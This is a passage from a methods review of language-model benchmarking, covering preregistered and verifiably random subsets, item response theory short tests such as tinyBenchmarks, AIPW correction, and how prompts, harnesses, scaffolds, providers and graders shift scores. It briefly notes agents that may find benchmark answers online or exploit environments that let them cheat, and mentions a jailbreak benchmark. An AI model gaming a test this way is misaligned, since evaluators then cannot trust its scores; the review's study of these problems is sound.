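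A researcher can try to game the procedure by registering the settings that have produced the most false findings so far, but it still blocked at least 60% of false findings in that case. It blocked at least half when Thomas and colleagues considered only one developer's models at a time, though there were few cases for each developer. Someone could also register several plans and mention only one. The wait for the next model is short, with a median of about ten days, but the method can't help a hospital choose between two existing models. The hospital would need new questions or a random draw that nobody could have predicted.

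### Taking the seed from a future public value

A team that publishes its seed may still have tried several and kept the one that gave the result it wanted. To prevent this, the team can first publish the list of items, the sampling method and the sample size, and name a future public random number as the seed.

Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff built a system for doing this with private items (*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, 2026). It is meant for checking the quality of a secret benchmark, but the same kind of draw could select test questions. The owner first publishes a cryptographic commitment to each item. *TRUCE* (2024), an earlier proposal for private benchmarks, compares a commitment to a locked box that others cannot see into and whose contents the owner cannot change before opening it. Several independent servers record when they received the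 commitments. The seed then comes from a public network that releases a new random value every three seconds. The system uses the value released two rounds after the one that was current when the owner signed the commitments. Anyone can later check that the owner opened the commitments selected by the draw.

The owner could cheat by preparing several commitments for the same data and showing only the one with the best draw. Suppose ten of 1,000 items are faulty and the draw selects 100. A single draw has a 35% chance of missing all ten, but with five secret attempts, the chance that at least one draw misses all ten is 88%. The owner could also see an unfavourable draw, blame a server failure and start again.

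Karamuk and colleagues counter both tricks by having the owner and the auditor agree on a name for the draw in advance. Each server accepts only one commitment under that name, and the auditor asks the servers directly which one they recorded. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest. The protocol cannot show that the list was complete, so an owner could remove awkward items before committing to it. A fixed seed also doesn't stop a team from trying several prompts on the chosen questions.

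### Running everything and reporting everything

Running the full benchmark removes the choice of subset but leaves the choice of benchmark, prompt and model variant. It also does not protect against a developer training the model on public test questions. In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), small, old T5 models deliberately trained on such questions beat the best listed models on parts of HELM Lite, a public leaderboard.

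A milder problem arises when researchers keep adjusting their models after seeing scores on the same test set. In theory this can make scores meaningless, but Dehghani and colleagues cite an analysis of machine learning competitions that found no significant effect.

If a team has already tried several subsets, it should report them all. In the example with 20 separate subsets, the average gap between the models has a standard error of 0.9 points, so it would show that the models are about equally good. But readers have to trust that the list is complete unless someone outside the team kept a log of the runs.

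The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one for multiple comparisons, divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With 20 subsets, a gap would have to exceed 12.1 points to be significant, instead of 7.8. This is stricter than necessary if the subsets overlap. The correction does not shrink the selected gap, so a team that reports only its best subset still exaggerates the difference.

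A team can also evade the correction by underreporting its attempts. If it tried 20 subsets but reports only five, the threshold falls to 10.3 points, and the chance of a false win for the favoured model rises from about 2.5% to 9.5%.

### Having someone else hold the questions

An outside body can keep the questions secret, run the models itself and publish the results. Developers then cannot pick the questions or train on them, as long as the body is independent and the questions do not leak.

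According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, and the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership quiet until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the questions was only verbal. Readers of the o3 scores needed to know about this arrangement, even though it does not show that OpenAI broke its promise.

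Even when an independent body runs the tests, developers can select their best results if the body lets them hide the others. Chatbot Arena ran its own tests, but developers could still choose among their private variants. A testing body should therefore limit the number of attempts or publish every score. Even then, a developer could make its attempts through different accounts unless the body checks who controls each account.

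### What readers can conclude from an unexplained subset

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) discusses a paper that used 48 of the 85 datasets in a public collection without explaining the choice. To show why this matters, it tests a deliberately silly method that throws away the first quarter of each data series before comparing them. The method beat the standard one on each of 20 selected datasets, but was clearly a bad idea on the full collection. A reader who saw only those 20 results could not tell whether the researchers had chosen the datasets fairly.

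An unexplained subset therefore permits cherry-picking but does not prove it. The team may have run out of money, copied an earlier study's list or taken the first items in the file. A benchmark missing from a model's results is even weaker evidence, because most models have no published score on most benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which is less than 3% of the possible combinations.

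The size of a gap can rule out some explanations. If the standard error of the gap is 4 points, a team comparing two equally good models would have to try about 3.5 million independent random subsets to expect one 20-point lead for its favourite. Trying different seeds is therefore not a realistic explanation for such a lead, but choosing individual questions after seeing the answers could easily produce it.

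If the team publishes the item identifiers, readers can run both models on the rest of the benchmark under the same protocol. If the lead largely disappears there, and the difference between the two leads is too big to be chance, the subset favoured the leading model. Readers still can't tell from this whether the team chose the subset for that reason.

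## Short tests built from earlier model answers

Some public leaderboards publish which items each model got right. Researchers can use these records to choose a small subset of a benchmark, run a new model on it and predict the model's score on the whole benchmark. Because they choose the items before the new model answers any, they are not cherry-picking, but the subset is not a random sample. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how closely the new model resembles the earlier ones.

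### Anchor points

Models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. If almost every earlier model got two items both right or both wrong, a new model's answer to one is good evidence of how it would do on the other.

*Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) used this pattern to find items that can each represent a group. It compared items by how confident models were in the correct answer. Testing on 1 to 30 of these representative items, called anchor points, ranked 87 combinations of model and prompt more accurately than testing on the same number of randomly drawn items.

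Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, adapted the method to plain records of right and wrong answers. They represent each item as a list of ones and zeros, one for each earlier model. A clustering algorithm then groups items with similar lists, forming as many groups as the short test will have items. The item nearest the centre of each group becomes its anchor point, weighted by the group's share of the benchmark. The new model answers only the anchor points, and its estimated score is the total weight of those it gets right.

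Suppose 1,000 items fall into groups of 500, 300 and 200, each represented by one anchor point. A model that gets the first two anchor points right and the third wrong has an estimated score of 50 + 30 = 80%, whereas an unweighted average would give 67%. A real test needs many more groups, since a single wrong answer on the first anchor point here would lower the estimated score by 50 percentage points.

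The method also fails if a new model's successes follow a different pattern from those of earlier models. Maia Polo and colleagues tried it on 40 models specialised in fields such as biology, finance and programming, and the errors grew. A biology model might answer a group's anchor point correctly but miss the finance questions it represents.

### The item response model

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, is a statistical model that estimates item difficulty and model ability together from answer records. In its two-parameter version, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is:

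P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and when they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The larger a is, the more steeply that chance rises as ability passes that point.

The last column of the table gives the expected score on a benchmark made up of equal numbers of easy items (a = 1, b = 0) and hard items (a = 2, b = 1).

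| Ability (θ) | Easy item | Hard item | Expected benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 2% | 14% |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 31% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Software first estimates a and b for every item from the earlier models' answers. For a new model, only its ability, θ, is unknown. Suppose the model gets the easy item right and the hard one wrong. The chance of that result is 26% at ability −1, 44% at 0, 37% at 1 and 10% at 2. Of these four abilities, 0 fits best, which gives a predicted benchmark score of 31%. An estimate from two answers is very rough, but 100 answers can narrow it considerably.

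The formula leaves out guessing, so a weak model's chance of a correct answer can fall to zero, although a random choice among four options is right 25% of the time. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-parameter version that adds a lower limit for guessing and an upper limit for items that even very able models sometimes miss.

### tinyBenchmarks and metabench

For their released tests, Maia Polo and colleagues grouped items by estimated item response parameters instead of raw answer records. They used a version of the formula with several abilities. The final estimate combines the weighted anchor-point score with a prediction that uses the formula to fill in the unasked items.

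They built and tested the method with records of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They used three quarters of the models to choose the items and the rest to check the predictions. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 items, the predictions were off by about two points on average, and by less than four points for all but one of the 99 test models. When the test models were the newest ones instead of a random selection, the average error was slightly under two points.

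For a model with 65% accuracy, the score from a simple random sample of 100 items would be off by about 3.8 points on average. Reducing that error to two points would take about 360 random items, so the design saves about 260 answers per model. For short multiple-choice questions, those answers would cost about a cent at the lowest price in the test by Freyer and colleagues. The saving matters much more for long programming tasks, or if a developer tests hundreds of saved versions of a model during training.

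Kipnis and colleagues built metabench, published in 2025, from the same six benchmarks. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes the method used. The method fits an item response model, divides the earlier models' range of abilities into bins, and selects the most informative item for each bin. A regression then converts the answers into a predicted score. The test averages 143 items per benchmark, or about 860 of the leaderboard's 29,000 in total. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao found that the method tends to do worse than others when only a few dozen earlier models are available, because the item response model then fits poorly.

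How informative an item is for a given model is measured by a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. More information means a more precise estimate of ability. The easy item in the example provides 0.20 units of information for a model with ability −1 and for a model with ability 1. The hard item provides 0.07 units for the first model and 1.00 for the second.

### Choosing items during the test

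*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) chooses items during the test, because the best items for a weak model are not the best for a strong one. After each answer, the method re-estimates the model's ability and selects the unused item that is most informative at that level. The final score is the ability estimate, θ, rather than a percentage, so models that answered different items can be compared on one scale, provided the item parameters are right.

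They estimated the parameters from 102 models and tested the method on six others, using 61 to 94 versions of each saved during training. They measured how far a model's rank on the short test was from its rank by accuracy on another benchmark for the same skill, and how erratically the score moved from one saved version to the next. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Method | Items per benchmark | Rank distance | Erratic movement |
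|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 100 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| Random items, ability | 100 | 10.6 | 17.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| metabench | 143 (average) | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| Fluid Benchmarking | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 |

Most of the improvement in ranking comes from scoring by ability, which helps even when the items are chosen at random. Choosing items during the test mainly makes scores steadier. Small differences in rank distance mean little, since plain random sampling did better with 50 items (15.2) than with 100. Neither measure tests how well Fluid Benchmarking would predict accuracy on a full benchmark.

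As a side effect, the method avoids items with a wrong answer key. Stronger models do no better than weaker ones on such items, so these items have low estimated discrimination and low information. In tests of 100 MMLU items, Hofmann and colleagues counted an average of 0.75 mislabelled items with random selection and 0.01 with their method.

When a new model is better than all the earlier ones, the test soon reaches items that no earlier model solved, and the records don't show which of those are harder. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the item parameters regularly.

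The items may also be too easy. Zhou and colleagues analysed 11 benchmarks and found that item difficulty rarely exceeded 1.0, while the ability of DeepSeek-V3, a leading model in late 2024, was well above 3.0. With a discrimination of 1, a model at 3.0 has an 88% chance of answering an item at 1.0 correctly. A short test drawn from such a benchmark can't measure a strong model precisely, whichever items are chosen.

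### Items that measure different abilities

Hofmann and colleagues assumed a single ability for each benchmark. In September 2026, the research institute Ai2 published *BenchMIRT*, a method for checking that assumption item by item. It fits an item response model with several abilities to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 items. The fit produced two main abilities, which Ai2 interprets as safety and general reasoning. This is unsurprising, since ten of the benchmarks came from a safety suite and the other six test reasoning. A different collection of benchmarks might well produce different abilities.

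WildJailbreak contains harmful requests designed to get around a model's safeguards, along with harmless prompts that check whether it refuses too often. Success on the harmful requests was associated mainly with safety, and success on the harmless ones mainly with general reasoning. A short version with a different mix of the two would therefore measure something different from the full benchmark, however good its individual items were. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers commonly group with safety benchmarks, depended much more on reasoning than on safety.

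### When the new model is stronger

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) is the most thorough criticism of designed subsets. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full records for at least 84 models. In one experiment, each method was built from a random three quarters of the models and tested on the rest. In the other, it was built from the weaker half of the models and tested on the top 30%. Each test model answered 50 items. The table shows the average difference, in points, between the predicted and actual scores.

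| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Weighted anchor points | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with correction (AIPW) | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression is fitted on earlier models' results to predict the full score from the 50 items. For models similar to those, applying it to a random sample worked better than the tinyBenchmarks method, so most of the benefit seems to come from the prediction rather than the choice of items. For stronger models, the regression's error was almost three times that of the plain average. Its training data included no high-scoring models, and such regressions tend to pull predictions towards the scores in their training data.

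Zhang and colleagues' averages only partly support their claim that random sampling beats every other method if it gets twice as many items, even for similar models. The claim holds for stronger models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points and the best method with 50 gave 4.0. For similar models, a plain random sample of 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, while the best method had an error of 2.7 with 50.

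The best method for stronger models was augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It starts with a random sample and uses the earlier models' records to predict how the new model will do on every item. If the sampled items are harder than the rest by these predictions, the estimate goes up. Suppose a model scores 70% on 50 of 1,000 items, and its predicted accuracy is 68% on those 50 and 72% on the rest. Because 95% of the items are untested, the correction adds 95% of the four-point difference, which raises the estimate to 73.8%.

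If every prediction is too low by the same amount, the result is unaffected, because only the difference between the two groups matters. Poor predictions only make the correction less useful. For stronger models, AIPW did better than the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its advantage shrank from 12.6% with 50 items to 2.3% with 200.

The experiment may have been too harsh, because it left out every model between the weaker half and the top 30%. A developer testing a new model usually has records of others that are nearly as good. Maia Polo and colleagues saw little loss of accuracy on the newest models, but they split the models by date, and newer models are not always better. They too warned that rapid progress could cause larger errors.

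Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao provide a fairer test. Their own method picks items that best predict earlier models' total scores while overlapping as little as possible. They used 30 earlier models and subsets of 10% of each benchmark. In the version below, the earlier models came from the bottom 70% and the stronger test models from the top 30%, so there was no gap between the two groups. The errors are root mean squares, which give large misses more weight than the averages in the previous table. The last two columns are calculated from the published rank correlations.

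| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Pairs in wrong order, similar | Pairs in wrong order, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao's method | 1.9 | 8.6 | 8% | 21% |
| tinyBenchmarks method | 2.4 | 4.1 | 10% | 15% |
| Random sample, plain average | 3.5 | 3.8 | 12% | 12% |
| Random sample with AIPW | 3.0 | 3.5 | 12% | 12% |

Closing the gap did not make the designed subsets reliable. The method that was best for similar models put about one in five pairs of stronger models in the wrong order. Unfamiliarity alone is much less of a problem. When the researchers left out all the models of one family, such as Google's or Meta's, and then tested on that family, their method's error stayed at 1.9 points.

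This partly answers the criticism by Zhang and colleagues. Choosing items carefully has some benefit for models similar to those whose answers were used to build the test, but the results confirm the criticism for stronger models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao recommend their method for monitoring training and for experiments with models below the frontier, and advise against using it on models much better or worse than those used to build the test.

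### Subsets chosen for difficulty or quality

People build some subsets to get harder or cleaner items rather than to predict the full score, often because leading models already score near the maximum on the full benchmark. If they choose hard items because certain models failed them, they put those models at a disadvantage.

Suppose models A and B each get 70% of a 1,000-item benchmark right, with the following overlap.

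| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 600 | 100 |
| A wrong | 100 | 200 |

On a subset made up of the 300 items that model A failed, A scores 0% and model B scores 33%, although the two do equally well on the whole benchmark. If A's answers can change between runs, A will get some of these items right on a second run, because some of its failures were due to chance, but B will probably still lead.

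Using the items that both models failed removes the unfairness between A and B, but still puts both at a disadvantage against other models. A third model with the same 70% overall score would do as badly only if it also failed all 200 of those items. Haas and colleagues created the same kind of disadvantage in SimpleQA Verified by favouring questions that three leading models had all got wrong. A later model's lead over those three on that set partly reflects the selection, so it is likely to overstate progress.

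GPQA Diamond does not have this problem, because its questions were selected based on how people answered them. But a Diamond score still does not estimate the score on the 448-question version. Diamond includes only questions that both experts answered correctly, which removes faulty questions and probably some of the hardest sound ones. This should raise scores. Most non-experts must also have answered the question incorrectly, so easy questions are removed, which should lower scores. The net effect can differ from one model to another.

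HealthBench Hard makes up a fifth of HealthBench. If a model scores 30% on it, that fifth contributes 6 points to the full score, and the rest could contribute from 0 to 80. The full score could be anywhere from 6% to 86%, even if no conversation can score below zero. Someone with both scores for many earlier models could learn to predict one from the other, but like any prediction based on earlier models, it would be less reliable for stronger ones.

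Which items are selected for quality can also depend on which models supply the answers. Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, flagged items on which weaker models beat stronger ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they flagged 4% of the items using six models from the Qwen2.5 family and 28% using six models from several families. They treat a flag as a reason for a person to check the item. Deleting every flagged item automatically would leave very different subsets depending on which six models were used.

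### Choosing between a random, stratified and designed subset

A simple random sample is the right choice whenever the new model may be stronger than the earlier ones, as is the case in most comparisons of newly released models. If earlier models' item-level results are available, researchers can apply AIPW to the same sample and report both that estimate and the plain average.

A proportional stratified sample is just as safe with a stronger model, because it also does not depend on the new model resembling earlier models. It is the better choice when reliable labels already divide the items into groups of different difficulty.

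A designed subset is worth building only for repeated tests of models within the range of ability that the records cover, such as saved versions from one training run. It also needs records from enough models. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao's method worked poorly with 15 earlier models and well with 30, so a new medical benchmark that only five models have taken has too few. The records need not always be complete, since *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes a way to use results from earlier models that answered different items. Users of a designed subset should occasionally run the full benchmark as a check, and switch to a random sample once new models score higher than those used to build the subset.

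## Fixing the test protocol

Two studies can use the same items and still get scores that aren't comparable. In 2023, for example, Meta's LLaMA-65B got a far lower MMLU score on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models, than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face found that three programs for running MMLU were in use, each with its own way of deciding which option a model had chosen.

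The original program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. HELM, Stanford's harness, checked whether the correct letter was the most likely continuation of the prompt. The lm-evaluation-harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full text of each option. LLaMA-65B scored about 64% with the original program and with HELM, but about 49% with the leaderboard's harness. Falcon-40B scored about 53% with the leaderboard's harness. It ranked above LLaMA-65B there, but below it with the other two programs.

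A standard harness runs every model with the same code, which makes scores within one leaderboard much easier to compare. But there are several standard harnesses, each with its own prompts and defaults, so researchers have to fix their own protocol before they run the test items.

| Choice | Fix before the test | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | One template, tried out only on development items | Full text, including standing instructions |
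| Worked examples | How many, which ones and in what order | The examples themselves |
| Option order | The same order for every model | The order shown for each item |
| Reasoning budget | Effort setting and a token limit that leaves room to finish | Tokens used and answers cut off |
| Temperature | One value for all, or each developer's recommended value | The value and the number of runs |
| Answer extraction | The rule for finding the answer in the reply | Raw replies and the number with no readable answer |
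| Tools and scaffold | Version, tools, internet access, time and step limits | Logs, cost and machine |
| Model provider | Company, interface and exact model version | Test dates, errors and retries |
| Grader | Grading model, prompt and criteria | Every grade, and agreement with people on a sample |

### Prompts and defaults in four harnesses

Epoch AI compared how four harnesses run GPQA Diamond. All four use the same questions and options, but their instructions and settings differ. A system message is a standing instruction that comes before the question.

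| Harness | Instruction to reason | Required answer format | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | None | 0 |
| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Think step by step | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | None | The letter of the final answer | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | None | A last line with "Answer:" and the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

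Epoch AI then tested different prompts and temperatures on OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread of about 12 questions out of 198. Repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much, so the spread may be due to chance.

The settings may still have a modest effect that GPQA Diamond is too small to reveal. Epoch AI thinks the prompt usually matters little for current reasoning models on simple benchmarks, although it mattered more for older models.

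### Developers' scores and independent runs

Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models, each from a different developer, and found no significant difference for any of them, even though developers choose their own prompts and settings, which could raise their scores. GPT-5, for example, scored 85.7% according to OpenAI and 84.5% in Epoch AI's runs. The largest gap was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, and the published scores were on average 0.7 points higher.

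This is good evidence against large exaggerations, but the check could easily have missed small ones. A gap had to reach about four to six points to count as significant, because Epoch AI's standard errors were between 2.0 and 3.2 points. Those errors mostly reflect which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Since the developers and Epoch AI used the same questions, a paired comparison would have been much more sensitive.

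There is also at least one large exception. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55% (±3 points) over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributes the gap to different settings but cannot say which ones, because evaluators often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

### Rewording the question and changing the options

Rewording the questions can also change scores. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five new versions of each of 52,935 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the models' ranking changed little. Scores may have fallen because the models had seen the original wording in training, or because some paraphrases lost a detail that the question needed.

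The stable order is only somewhat reassuring, because the models' average scores on the original wording ranged from 24%, about what guessing gives, to 87%. Models that far apart will keep their order under almost any rewording, but models one point apart may not.

Worked examples in the prompt can also change a score, as they did for GPT-4 on MedQA. The examples should come from the training or development split, because an example from the test split reveals the answer to a test question.

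For multiple-choice questions, researchers also have to decide how to present the options. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, gave 11 models the same 3,154 medical questions in seven formats. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects in MMLU. Besides the standard format, there were versions that:

- always put the correct option in position D
- removed the letters
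- used Roman numerals
- asked for the three wrong options
- replaced the correct option with "None of the provided options"
- gave no options at all

| Model | Average of seven formats | Correct option replaced with "None" | Right in all seven formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 64.1% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 55.2% | 45.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7% | 63.5% | 54.1% |

GPT-5-mini gets 58.0% of questions right in all seven formats, far below its average of 84.4%, but most of the gap comes from one format. A model cannot get more questions right in all seven formats than it gets right in its worst one, and GPT-5-mini gets only 64.1% right in the "None" version. The other six formats together lower its score by only another six points.

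The "None" version also changes the task. Many exam questions ask for the best or most likely answer, and when that option is removed, choosing the next best one is sometimes reasonable. Some of the inconsistency is probably also ordinary variation between runs, because each model answered each version only once.

The format can still determine how models rank. Gemini 2.5 Flash is 0.3 points ahead of GPT-OSS-120B on average accuracy, but 8.5 points behind it on the share of questions answered correctly in every format.

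The wrong options also affect a score. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the questions and showed the three models only the options, the models typically got 40% to 50% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Rewriting or removing an option can therefore take away clues, and removing one also changes the number of choices.

### Reasoning budget and temperature

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Cocchieri and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at low effort to save money, but ran the cheaper GPT-OSS models at medium effort. They describe these reasoning budgets as comparable, but the difference could explain some of GPT-OSS-120B's advantage over Gemini.

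A poor choice of reasoning setting for the baseline can make an improvement look much larger than it is. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Before the edit, the model ran in its long "thinking" mode. On 93% of the problems, it repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write). With thinking switched off, which is the default, the unedited model scores 44% to 52%. The edit fixed a fault in the thinking mode, but users could already get about the same score without the edit by keeping the default setting.

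More reasoning is therefore not always better, but a tight token limit can also lower a score by cutting answers off. According to Epoch AI, testing gpt-oss-120B properly on GPQA Diamond takes more than 32,000 tokens. A pilot on development items will show how often a model reaches the limit.

Temperature is hard to standardise because setting it to zero for every model may take some of them away from the setting their developers recommend. Epoch AI uses each model's default. Cocchieri and colleagues used zero for non-reasoning models and the default for reasoning models. Either policy works if the study applies it consistently and reports it. Researchers should also check that the setting takes effect, because some providers do not support every option.

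### Reading the answer from the reply

A strict rule for extracting the answer from a reply can push a model's score below chance. In Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond runs, a reply had to contain "Answer:" and a letter. Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 averaged 15%, and open-mistral-7b averaged 13%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A score of 15% would mean that about 40% of a model's replies were unreadable if it was only guessing, and more if it knew some of the answers. These scores measure the models' ability to follow a format as much as their knowledge of science.

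A strict format rule is reasonable when the format matters in use, for example when another program has to read the reply. When the aim is to measure knowledge, the software should accept any clear answer. Researchers can save the raw replies and check by hand a sample of the ones the software couldn't read. If they then change the rule, they should rescore every model's saved replies, including those of models that did well under the old rule.

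### Tools, scaffolds and test machines

Scaffolds have a much larger effect than prompts. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Each scaffold comes with its own prompts, settings and tools, so naming only the model leaves out much of what was tested.

The machine an agent works on is also part of the protocol. A missing program can make a task impossible, and OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. An agent with web access may find the benchmark's answers online, so evaluators have to keep a list of blocked sites up to date. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the computing resources available to an agent also affect its score, so memory and time limits are worth recording.

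Epoch AI considers the machine's effect moderate compared with the scaffold's, unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat on many tasks.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two setups

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the test setup can change a leading model's score. It consists of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline, so 100% means the model completed every level in no more actions than that baseline.

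In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

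ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, however, it was reporting results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The second setup uses a provider adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs for both setups on a non-public set of games.

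| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

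The adapter cost less at every level of reasoning effort, so its higher scores did not come from spending more. Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points in the standard setup but by only about three with the adapter. The effect of one protocol choice can depend heavily on another, so a correction derived in one setup may be useless in a different one.

The setup can also change which model appears to lead. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the provider adapter, but it scored 70.3% in the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's announcement in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra in the standard setup, at 79% (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026).

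Fable 5.2 is therefore 8.7 points ahead when both models use the standard setup. Comparing its 79% with Astra's 100% would instead put it 21 points behind. None of these figures shows how Fable 5.2 would do if it could also keep its reasoning between actions.

Outside researchers have raised scores further with a custom scaffold. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this scaffold, compared with 13.3% in the official setup and 38.3% in OpenAI's.

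Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, this time at maximum effort, and kept the higher of the two scores. This inflates the result, but it could hardly explain a rise from 13% to 95%.

### Interfaces and providers

Researchers usually access a model through an API, and the type of API can affect the score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own API and the common Chat Completions format on tau-bench, a test of customer service agents. Both figures come from companies with an interest in high scores, but anyone with access to both interfaces can check them. For clinical products such as OpenEvidence, researchers also have to choose between the API and the browser version.

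Testing an open model also involves choosing a provider, because many companies host the same model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, averaging four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model, and the problem was worse for newer models such as GLM-4.6 than for established ones such as Qwen3.

Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or unfinished replies. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as wrong if it still failed. Under that rule, a model that would answer 80% of questions correctly scores 72% if a tenth of its requests still fail, at random. Epoch AI does not normally score its leaderboard this way, so the experiment shows how much provider faults can lower scores if nobody corrects for them.

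Some faults produce no error message. Several providers cut replies off below their advertised token limit. When requests for gpt-oss went through OpenRouter to Amazon Bedrock, the reasoning setting did not reach Bedrock, so low, medium and high effort gave the same performance. Anyone comparing effort levels through that route would have wrongly concluded that effort makes no difference.

The developer's own API is a sensible reference, and researchers can run a short test on it to check that another provider gives similar scores. Epoch AI warns that developers' APIs often offer weaker data security than other providers, which matters if the test questions are secret. In that case, researchers can run this check with public questions instead.

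### Graders and simulated users

Cocchieri and colleagues used a second language model, Qwen3-32B, to match each free-text answer to one of the original options. In a sample of 300 matches, people agreed with 95.5%. When an answer matched no option, a stronger model decided whether it was correct anyway. A medical expert reviewed 200 of those decisions and judged about 81% fully correct, 7% partly acceptable and the rest wrong.

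At most a tenth of the answers on any dataset reached this stage, so with an error rate of about 12%, wrong decisions would affect about 1% of free-text answers. That is small compared with the gaps between the models in the table, but it could reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores.

Changing graders can be fairer when the usual grader is itself being tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the second-stage grading decisions for the other models, and GPT-5-mini made them for Gemini. This kept Gemini from grading its own answers, but its score came from a different grader than the other models' scores. Having both graders mark a shared sample of answers would show whether one is more lenient.

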